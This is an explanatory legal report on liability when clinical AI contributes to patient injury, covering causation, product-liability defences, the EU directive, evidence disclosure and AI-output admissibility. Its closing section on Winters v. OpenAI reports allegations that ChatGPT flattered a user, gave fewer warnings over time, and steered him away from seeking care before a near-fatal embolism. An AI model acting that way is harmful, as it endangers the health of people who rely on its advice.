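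Judges also distrust precise numbers for single events. In *Nulty* (2013), a case about the cause of a fire, the Court of Appeal warned against a mathematical approach and said that a judge must have rational grounds for finding the case for a proposed cause stronger than the case against it. In the sepsis case, the 0.75 comes from repeated experiments, the 0.8 partly from what people say they would have done, and the 0.6 from medical studies of other patients. Multiplying them suggests more precision than the last two numbers support. But a judge who never considers the chain as a whole can find causation proved when it probably did not exist. It is safer to decide each link and then ask whether the complete account is still convincing.

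### How the choice of breach changes the chain

The three links apply if the breach was using a faulty model. Suppose the woman instead proves that any competent nurse would have called a senior doctor about her confusion, whatever the screen showed. Causation then doesn't depend on the model's output or on how the nurse would have reacted to a different output. The only remaining link is whether earlier treatment would have worked. Its probability is 0.6, so the woman wins whether or not the court multiplies the probabilities of the links.

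By contrast, a claim that the hospital failed to test the model adds a step to proving causation, because the woman would have to show that proper testing would probably have revealed the weakness and led the hospital to correct it. Lawyers therefore have a reason to accuse the nurse even if they believe the hospital was more to blame.

In *Bolitho*, a doctor never came to see a child who was struggling to breathe, and she said she wouldn't have put a tube in his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords held that the claimant could still succeed by showing that failing to do so would itself have been negligent. The hospital in the sepsis case therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that its nurse would have carelessly ignored an urgent recommendation. That would remove the doubt from the second link, but the product would still be only 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

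### Exceptions to the ordinary causation test

When several breaches contribute to one injury, an English court may accept that each made a material contribution. Mishcon de Reya says the principle covers contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. Suppose the low score, a lost blood sample and a negligently unfilled shift each delayed treatment by an hour, and any two hours of delay would have caused the shock. Removing any one of them would still have left two hours of delay, so none passes the but-for test. According to Clyde & Co, the Taskforce saw no reason in principle why the approach could not apply to AI. The approach would not help the woman if the doubt is whether any treatment could have saved her.

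A rarer exception comes from *Fairchild* (2002), in which workers had inhaled asbestos at several jobs and scientists could not show which exposure caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that each employer had materially increased the risk. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce suggested the opacity of AI might similarly lead courts to treat causation differently. The Taskforce also said that experts can sometimes fill gaps in the evidence through experiments, and replay is an experiment of this kind. If experts can rerun the model, a court has less reason to relax the usual rule on causation.

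Without a replay, the woman might rely on statistics. In the earlier example, the model rated 40% of sepsis patients on beta-blockers as low risk, compared with 15% of the others. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the 25-point difference would account for 62.5% of the low-risk ratings among patients on beta-blockers. English courts have considered this kind of reasoning, including in *XYZ v Schering* (2002), a claim about contraceptive pills and blood clots. The claimants needed to show that the newer pills had at least doubled the risk, and failed to do so. Berz notes that judges are still reluctant to accept a probability about a population in place of proof about one person.

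### Damage

The woman's septic shock is clearly an injury, so any dispute over damage would mostly be about the amount. Experts would try to separate the harm caused by the delay from the harm sepsis would have caused anyway. A patient usually has no claim in negligence if the software wrongly ranked them as low risk but they recovered without any extra illness.

About half of American states, unlike England, allow some compensation for a lost chance of a better medical outcome. In *Herskovits* (1983), a Washington court let a claim go ahead over a delayed lung cancer diagnosis that reduced a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. These states generally apply the rule to the medical outcome and still require proof of the earlier links in the causal chain. Under a fully proportional rule, the woman would receive $360,000 for a loss of $1 million, instead of the full amount or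 nothing.

### What jurors may think

In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist had used no AI, in some the AI had also missed the problem, and in others the AI had found it. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care.

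| | No AI | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection, since the differences from the version without AI could be due to chance. Disagreeing with it considerably weakened the radiologist's defence. Participants who also learned how often the AI was wrong were generally less likely to side with the patient. A defence lawyer would therefore want to tell the jury how often the AI raises false alarms, which is possible only if the hospital has measured this.

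An earlier American experiment, by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), varied the advice as well as the response. About 2,000 adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and harmed the patient. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's perceived liability, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not have the same effect. This suggests that jurors don't punish doctors simply for using AI, and may treat its advice as evidence of what was reasonable.

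Participants in these experiments read short descriptions and judged alone, without expert witnesses, cross-examination or discussion. The results also provide little evidence about English trials, where a judge decides the case and gives written reasons. The results could still affect settlements in the United States, because lawyers value a claim by predicting what a jury would do.

The British public also tends to blame clinicians and hospitals more than technology companies. In a survey quoted by the law firm Bevan Brittan, 34% would hold the individual clinician responsible for a problem that AI had missed, and 24% would hold the trust or hospital responsible. Another 20% favoured shared responsibility, and 6% chose the technology company.

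### The liability-sink argument

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the clinician to a heat sink, the part of a machine that absorbs unwanted heat, because the clinician absorbs liability for a recommendation without controlling how the system produced it. Lawton, an intensive-care doctor who works on clinical AI, declares his own potential liability as an interest.

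The argument is as much about evidence as fairness. To sue a developer, a patient has to find and prove a defect in complex software, and English product liability law may not cover software sold by itself. Lawton and colleagues point out that a claim against the clinician does not require such extensive proof of causation. In the sepsis figures, a claim against the nurse requires proof of one causal link, while a claim against those responsible for the model requires three or more. NHS Resolution agrees that patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation than the developer.

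In England, the nurse would not normally pay damages herself, because her employer is liable and the NHS scheme covers them. This weakens the argument if "liability" means paying damages. But vicarious liability still depends on a finding that she was at fault, and Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians involved in a harmful event can suffer depression, anxiety or worse. A trust can seek a contribution from the developer, but the contract may exclude it, and the trust has the same trouble proving a defect. Among other remedies, Lawton and colleagues suggest redesigning the software to predict the effects of different treatments instead of recommending one. The clinician would then understand her decision, though the prediction could still be wrong.

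The Medical Protection Society took up the argument in its June 2026 report, *Closing the AI Liability Gap*. According to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the society says NHS staff are "unfairly exposed" because the law does not clearly define AI systems as products. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best control the risk. The society has a financial interest in this because it pays claims on behalf of its members. In the sepsis case, its principle would put most responsibility on the vendor and the hospital, which could have tested the model on patients taking beta-blockers.

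*AI in the NHS*, by JMW, a law firm that represents injured patients, calls the society's fears misplaced. It argues that clinicians have to use their own judgement to verify a suggested treatment, and that the law has adapted to new medical techniques before. That argument is persuasive for a doctor who has time to consider a treatment plan, but less so for a triage nurse who cannot see that one output was computed from another.

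### The American Medical Association's proposal

American doctors have more reason to worry about being found personally liable. Many carry their own insurance, and insurers must report any malpractice payment made for a named doctor to a national database that hospitals consult. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The association also wants AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the association would hold that organisation responsible for resulting errors.

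The part about mandatory use is the strongest, because a doctor who cannot refuse a tool has little control over its risk. The broader protection may achieve less than doctors hope, because if the product's instructions require them to verify every output, a doctor who missed an error arguably did not use it as intended. Protecting doctors completely would also leave some patients with only the harder claim against the developer, unless legislators made that claim easier at the same time.

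Hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring performance, according to Bettelheim, because they find it hard to identify flaws in opaque systems. A model's internal workings are hard for a hospital to inspect, but only the hospital knows its own staffing, thresholds and screens. The device makers' association AdvaMed has focused on regulation instead of liability. It wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring duties out of proportion to a product's risk. In Britain, the trade association techUK has asked for clearer liability and shared responsibility, which could increase or reduce its members' liability, depending on how responsibility is divided.

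### Professional discipline

A regulator can act against a clinician whether or not the patient sues. In England, the Nursing and Midwifery Council would handle the triage nurse's case and consider whether her fitness to practise is impaired now. A single honest mistake that she has understood and corrected will often not amount to impairment. Repeatedly signing AI-drafted notes without reading them would be more serious, and changing a record after the patient collapsed could end her career.

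State boards discipline clinicians in the United States. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards advised that doctors who choose to use AI remain responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. This advice lets a board consider whether a doctor's response was reasonable, but it gives little help to a doctor whose employer chose to use the AI.

### The National Commission's recommendations

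Uncertainty about liability may also discourage hospitals from using good systems. Members of the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed that this uncertainty was a significant obstacle to adoption, according to its minutes. Browne Jacobson reports that 77% to 88% of respondents in each group that answered the Commission's call for evidence found the legal framework insufficient or saw significant gaps in it.

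The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its final recommendations on 10 September, the same day as NHS Resolution's guidance. It proposed a shared-responsibility model in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, contracts between manufacturers and providers should set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff do not bear full responsibility after a system is installed. The Commission also wants the health department to bring organisations together to ensure that patients have redress after substandard care.

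Contracts can decide which organisation finally pays, but they don't change what an injured patient has to prove. The National Commission recognised the danger of clinicians becoming liability sinks. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection's Sarah Townley called it disappointing that the Commission's report made no specific recommendations on product liability law. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing that subject and planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026. The government has said it will respond to the National Commission separately.

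## Claims against developers and access to their evidence

An injured patient can also sue the companies that made the software. The woman in the sepsis case could sue the vendor of the triage model and the company that built the language-model product. To win against either, she needs evidence about the software's design and testing, and the companies hold most of it.

### What the claimant has to prove

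American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect.

| Defect | What the claimant has to show | Possible argument in the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous; many states also require proof that a safer design was practical | The model relied on the pulse and ignored the medication list |
| Manufacture | This copy departed from the maker's own design | The hospital's installation loaded a damaged file |
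| Warning | The maker did not adequately warn of a risk that it knew or should have known about | The manual did not mention drugs that slow the heart |

Manufacturing defect claims are rare with software because copies are normally identical. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless, although the tests for design and warning defects often require nearly the same proof. She must still prove that the defect caused her injury, so the doubts about the nurse's reaction and the effect of earlier treatment remain.

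A proposed alternative design has to be safer overall. Suppose the woman's expert builds a version of the triage model that also reads the medication list. It rates 60 of the hospital's 400 other sepsis patients from last year as low risk, while the original rated 80 that way. But it also flags 1,000 more patients who do not have sepsis, so staff would have to review 50 extra patients for each additional case they found. The vendor would argue that a busy department could not handle the extra reviews. The woman's lawyer would answer that a review takes minutes and septic shock is often fatal.

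In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes a producer strictly liable if a product is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The Act covers goods, and a triage model that the vendor runs on its own servers may not count as goods. If it doesn't, the woman would have to prove that the vendor was negligent.

### The main defences

American developers similarly argue that software is a service or information, not a product. In 2020, a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument for a risk score that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Courts have been less receptive when the complaint concerns how software works. Crowell & Moring's *Unhappy consumers will drive the next wave of AI lawsuits* describes a suit against Cerner, a supplier of hospital record systems. The patient alleged that a flaw in how the system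 set the start times of doctors' orders had delayed monitoring of his blood oxygen after surgery. A drop in his oxygen went unnoticed, and he suffered brain damage. He settled with the hospital and the doctor, then sued Cerner for negligent design and failure to warn.

A trial judge ruled for Cerner, but an appeals court revived the claim in 2022. Virginia does not recognise strict liability, but Schindel (2023), in *LS&HC Horizons 2023*, notes that the court treated the software as a product. She leaves open whether the decision is an outlier. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its chatbot expressed. A company that sells medical advice written by a language model could argue that the harm came from the ideas in that advice.

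Developers can also invoke the learned intermediary rule, under which the maker of a prescription drug or device has to warn the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. If the triage vendor had warned the hospital about beta-blockers and the hospital had not told its nurses, a warning claim against the vendor would probably fail. If the vendor had given no warning, the woman would still have to show that a warning would have changed what staff did. The rule depends on the clinician being able to use the warning to judge the product, which is doubtful if the nurse has only seconds to read a score. The rule generally does not protect a company against design claims.

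Some device makers have a further defence based on federal approval. In *Riegel* (2008), a case about a burst catheter, the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, bars state-law claims that would add to the FDA's requirements or differ from them. A patient can still sue over a breach of those requirements if state law provides a matching claim. The Court had held in *Lohr* (1996) that the 510(k) route does not generally bar claims, because it tests a device's equivalence to one already on the market rather than its safety. Most AI devices reach the market through that route, so their makers can seldom use this defence. Makers of software outside FDA oversight cannot use it either, because their software has no FDA approval.

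### The Alabama heart-screening case

A vendor's contract may say that clinicians make all medical decisions. Bettelheim says this is why a software developer escaped liability for a death in Alabama, but the opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia, 2023) gives a more complicated explanation.

Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in August 2015 because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic used a screening programme from the company HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the results to HeartWise, whose employees typed them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal according to set protocols. The software rated the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died in October of an inherited disease of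 the heart muscle. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died and that he did not believe HeartWise had received the images.

Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons. Under the licence, HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data and return the report, while the clinic kept the final say on patient care. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and having accurate protocols, but the widow had not alleged mistakes in either and had no evidence of any. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but she had not claimed this in her complaint and her experts had not supported it. One of them, a cardiologist, said that the programme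 was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put Sampson through it, but that he was not criticising HeartWise.

The errors she did allege, such as misreading the heart tracing and failing to refer Sampson to a cardiologist, were errors of medical care. A separate Alabama statute governs claims over such errors, and she had conceded that it did not cover HeartWise.

The court also revived part of her case. She claimed that HeartWise's website had misrepresented what the programme could detect, and the majority held that a jury could find Sampson had relied on the website. Justice Cook disagreed because Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about the programme from his sister. The court sent the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors back to the trial court too, because those defendants had never asked for a ruling on them.

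The decision therefore does not establish that a licence protects a developer from its own mistakes. It is also only a loose guide to cases about trained models, because the software applied fixed protocols. It does offer a practical lesson in how to frame a claim. The woman in the sepsis case should allege that the triage vendor's model gives falsely low scores to patients on beta-blockers, and have an expert test that, rather than accuse the vendor of failing to diagnose her.

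Claimants may also try to sue the hospital as a seller of products. The Alabama Supreme Court (2024) let a patient bring product and warranty claims against a hospital operator, but held that the medical standard of care applied to all of them. A patient who sues a hospital in Alabama under product law must therefore still prove substandard care.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes claims against developers much easier. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A model that went on sale in 2025 normally stays under the 1985 rules, even if it injures someone in 2028. Courts may have to decide whether a major update turns an old model into a new product.

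EU countries have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, patients there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, because directives bind only states. They would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible, or claim compensation from the state.

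The directive defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that users reach over the internet, but it excludes information as such. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper that printed a harmful health tip was not a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A language-model company would have a weak argument if it compared its output to that article, because the patient would be complaining about the system that generates the advice, which the directive covers.

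A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, any ability the product has to keep learning after sale and the needs of the people who will use it. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts must also consider its failure to do so. A model meant to find patients at risk of sepsis could be such a product.

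The contract defence is much weaker under the directive, because a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A mistake by someone else, such as the triage nurse, does not reduce what the company owes the patient either. The company can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict this defence.

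Under the directive, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a vendor could not comply by delivering only a file of model weights.

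The court must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she has to prove is likely.

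The directive's introductory text gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity. It adds that the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to prove.

If the sepsis case happened in the EU under the new rules, the court could presume causation, because the replays suggest a defect and septic shock is a typical result of missing sepsis. The vendor would then have to disprove it. On the earlier figures, the woman had a 0.64 probability of going into shock anyway. The directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, so this probability might be enough for the vendor in Ireland, where civil courts use the balance of probabilities, but probably not in Germany, where a judge has to be firmly convinced.

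These rules do not help a patient who sues a hospital for using AI carelessly. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims against hospitals still depend on each country's law.

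### Rights to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the AI Act could give some patients a way to get evidence without suing. Once the postponed rules apply, the woman could use it to get an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only systems on the high-risk list that includes emergency triage. Most medical devices are high-risk through the Act's other list, so a patient whose cancer an image-reading program missed would generally have no right under Article 86.

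The duty also falls on the hospital, not the developer. A hospital could explain that the score had influenced the nurse but not know why the score was low.

The EU's data protection law may sometimes give patients more information. A person subject to a decision based solely on automated processing can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could make the same argument about a triage score that nurses almost always follow. In a 2025 case about a phone company that had refused a woman a contract, the court held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company could instead say how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the sepsis case, that would mean telling the patient what score she would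 have received with a faster pulse. The court also held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

### Preserving and testing the software

A lawyer's first step is to stop the evidence from disappearing. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence begins only when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit. The woman's lawyer should therefore write to the hospital and both companies at once, identifying the software versions and the date, and ask a judge for an order if they refuse. A vendor that replaced its model in a routine update before anyone connected the model with her illness probably breached no duty.

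Courts can order technology companies to keep large amounts of data. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing newspapers' copyright claims ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy, and the obligation ended that autumn. An order to preserve data about one patient would be much narrower.

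Each side then has to give the other relevant documents, a process called discovery in America and disclosure in England. The woman's lawyer would ask for the model's validation results (including any broken down by medication), its list of known risks, complaints from other hospitals, and the record of changes. Internal emails could matter as much as the model, since they might show that an engineer had raised the beta-blocker problem before the sale. American courts can also compel companies outside the lawsuit to produce documents, and English courts can do so under narrower conditions. This would be necessary if the language-model product ran on another company's model.

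Vendors often object that the material is a trade secret. This objection rarely defeats a request completely. A judge can limit access to the lawyers and experts, require them to inspect the material on a secure computer, and bar them from using it elsewhere. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered confidential access to the source code of software that had analysed DNA evidence, because the defendant needed to challenge the software's reliability.

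Source code is less useful for a trained model, whose behaviour depends largely on the numbers it learned. Testing is usually more informative, and it exposes less of what the vendor wants to keep secret. American federal rules let a party ask to copy, test or sample electronically stored information. In the sepsis case, the vendor could run the preserved model on its own servers while experts from both sides watched. The experts would agree beforehand on the altered pulse, the controls and the number of runs. They would not need to take a copy of the model, and neither side could discard an unwelcome result.

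The main difficulty for the claimant is cost. Each side has to pay its experts, and it may take months of legal argument to arrange a test that runs in an afternoon. A judge can reduce the cost by appointing a neutral expert or, in England, telling the parties to share one, but claims for small injuries may still not be worth bringing.

### When the evidence is missing

If a company has lost or withheld evidence, a court may be able to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have harmed the company's case. Berz argues that English case law already allows this when the opacity of AI leaves gaps in the evidence, particularly if a party failed to preserve or disclose information it controlled. In *Keefe* (2010), a shipping company had a duty to measure the noise its crew worked in but had not done so. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach deprives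 the claimant of evidence risks adverse findings.

| Rules | When they apply | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | A party did not take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence, and nothing can replace it | Order measures to repair the harm to the other side; tell the jury to assume the worst only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence |
| England | A party did not keep or produce evidence it controlled and has no good explanation | Draw an inference, normally only if other evidence already supports the claim |
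| EU directive | A company fails to comply with the duty to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal | Presume that the product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise |

The American rule is the hardest for a patient to use, because companies delete old models for many ordinary reasons. The EU rule does not require bad intent, but a vendor that has already deleted its model may be able to avoid it by saying that the evidence is no longer at its disposal. The patient would then have to rely on the presumption for cases of excessive difficulty, and use other evidence, such as results from similar patients, to show that a defect was likely.

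An inference from missing evidence must also be limited to what that evidence could have shown. If the triage vendor deleted its model after receiving the lawyer's letter, a judge could reasonably infer that a replay would have shown the effect of the pulse. The deletion would not be evidence of whether earlier treatment would have prevented the shock. The judge should not penalize the hospital for a deletion it could not prevent, although the woman's lawyer could ask why the hospital signed a contract that gave it no right to preserve the model.

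### Heat maps and rationales in court

Whether a court will accept an AI system's explanation as evidence depends on what the lawyer wants it to prove. A lawyer can use the text on the triage nurse's screen to show what the nurse could read, even if the text is false, and can use the hospital's log to show that the text is authentic. If the lawyer offers the same text to prove that the system made its recommendation because the patient's pulse was normal, the court needs a reason to believe the text is true.

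In American federal courts, that reason normally has to come from an expert. Under Rule 702, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong.

Suppose a radiologist testifies that image-reading software detected a tumour but discounted it, because the heat map is bright there. The other side could point out that some heat maps barely change when researchers scramble the model. The radiologist would need tests showing that this heat map method accurately reflects how this model works. An expert who had covered the tumour in the image, rerun the software and compared the result with covering other areas would have much stronger evidence. A language model's rationale is even weaker evidence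 that what it says is true, because the expert has no method to defend except trust in the text.

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it may not apply if nobody calls an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The medical equivalent would be a patient telling the jury that a chatbot read her chart and found negligence. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee responsible for the evidence rules used a similar example, an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis.

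In response, the committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability tests of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. It published a draft in August 2025, and the public comments were mixed. Some critics said that "machine-generated" evidence could include ordinary location data and security footage. Others feared that poorer litigants could not afford the experts they would need. In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being.

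Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the committee's preferred redraft. The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence and requires notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the output, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had suggested independent validation tests. The redraft could exclude a system's own rationale offered without other support, because someone other than the system would ordinarily have to explain how it produced the output.

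The redraft may never become law. At a meeting in October, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, any version would be more than three years away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

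The delay matters less in malpractice cases than elsewhere, because most states already require an expert to testify about the standard of care. State courts, which hear most of these cases, also have their own evidence rules. Still, National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that a hearing under a rule like 707 would require error rates, validation studies and details of the training data. A vendor that wanted to use its software's output in its own defence would then have to disclose information it might prefer to keep secret.

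### Winters v. OpenAI

In July 2026, Scott Winters of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. Whether it was the first depends on how such suits are defined, because Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) had reported in May on a suit by a family who blamed ChatGPT's advice about mixing drugs for their son's overdose.

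The following allegations come from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). Winters had chronic bowel and prostate problems and began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. That October it told him to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh. As the conversations grew longer and more personal, it gave such advice less often. ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan. When he reported dizzy spells, it advised him to stay in his recliner and suggested that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes.

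On 13 July 2025, Winters nearly died when blood clots blocked arteries in both lungs. His doctors said immobility had probably caused the clots. Hours before the emergency, he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was "not something dangerous". The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's replies drew on his religious faith and discouraged him from seeking care.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). No ruling on the claims had appeared by mid-November 2026. Winters got the advice directly from ChatGPT rather than through a clinician, so OpenAI would find it hard to use the learned intermediary defense. It could argue that he was partly at fault for relying on a chatbot. In California, that argument would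 reduce his damages if it succeeded, but it would not defeat the claim.

Winters has a saved conversation, which many patients lack. If it is complete and authentic, it proves what he told ChatGPT, what ChatGPT replied and when. It can show whether warnings became less frequent if the court sees the whole history, not only the messages that either side selects. It may also contain his statements that he was following the advice.

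The conversation cannot prove that he stayed in the recliner because of the advice, since he may have felt too ill to move. His family could give evidence about why he stayed there. The conversation also cannot establish that sitting still caused the clots or that a doctor would have found them in time, which are medical questions.

The conversation is also an incomplete record of what the model received. The complaint describes a feature, introduced in April 2025, that builds memories from a user's past chats in the background and uses them in later replies. Some of the text that shaped a reply may therefore not appear in the conversation. Only OpenAI could supply the stored memories and its hidden instructions to the model as they stood on a given day.

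To show that the design was defective, Winters's experts would want to know how GPT-4o usually responded to messages like his. They could keep the conversation and memories fixed up to the message about his groin, generate the next reply 100 times, and count how often the model urged him to get medical help. If it did so in 95 runs, the reply he received was unusual, but if it did so in only five, the problem was systematic. They should not regenerate the whole conversation, because each new reply would change what followed.

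The test requires the version of the model that was in use when the messages were sent. The name GPT-4o covered several versions, and OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company had already withdrawn one version in April 2025, about ten weeks before the messages that matter most, because it flattered users too much. A newer model that handles the same messages well might show that a safer design was possible by the time it was built, but it would not show how the old one behaved.

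Particle's *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health* reports that OpenAI said the chats in the overdose case involved an older version no longer available to the public. A company can withdraw a model and still keep its files. Winters's lawyers therefore need to find out whether OpenAI still has the July 2025 version and the software that ran it, and if so, ask the court to order OpenAI to preserve both.
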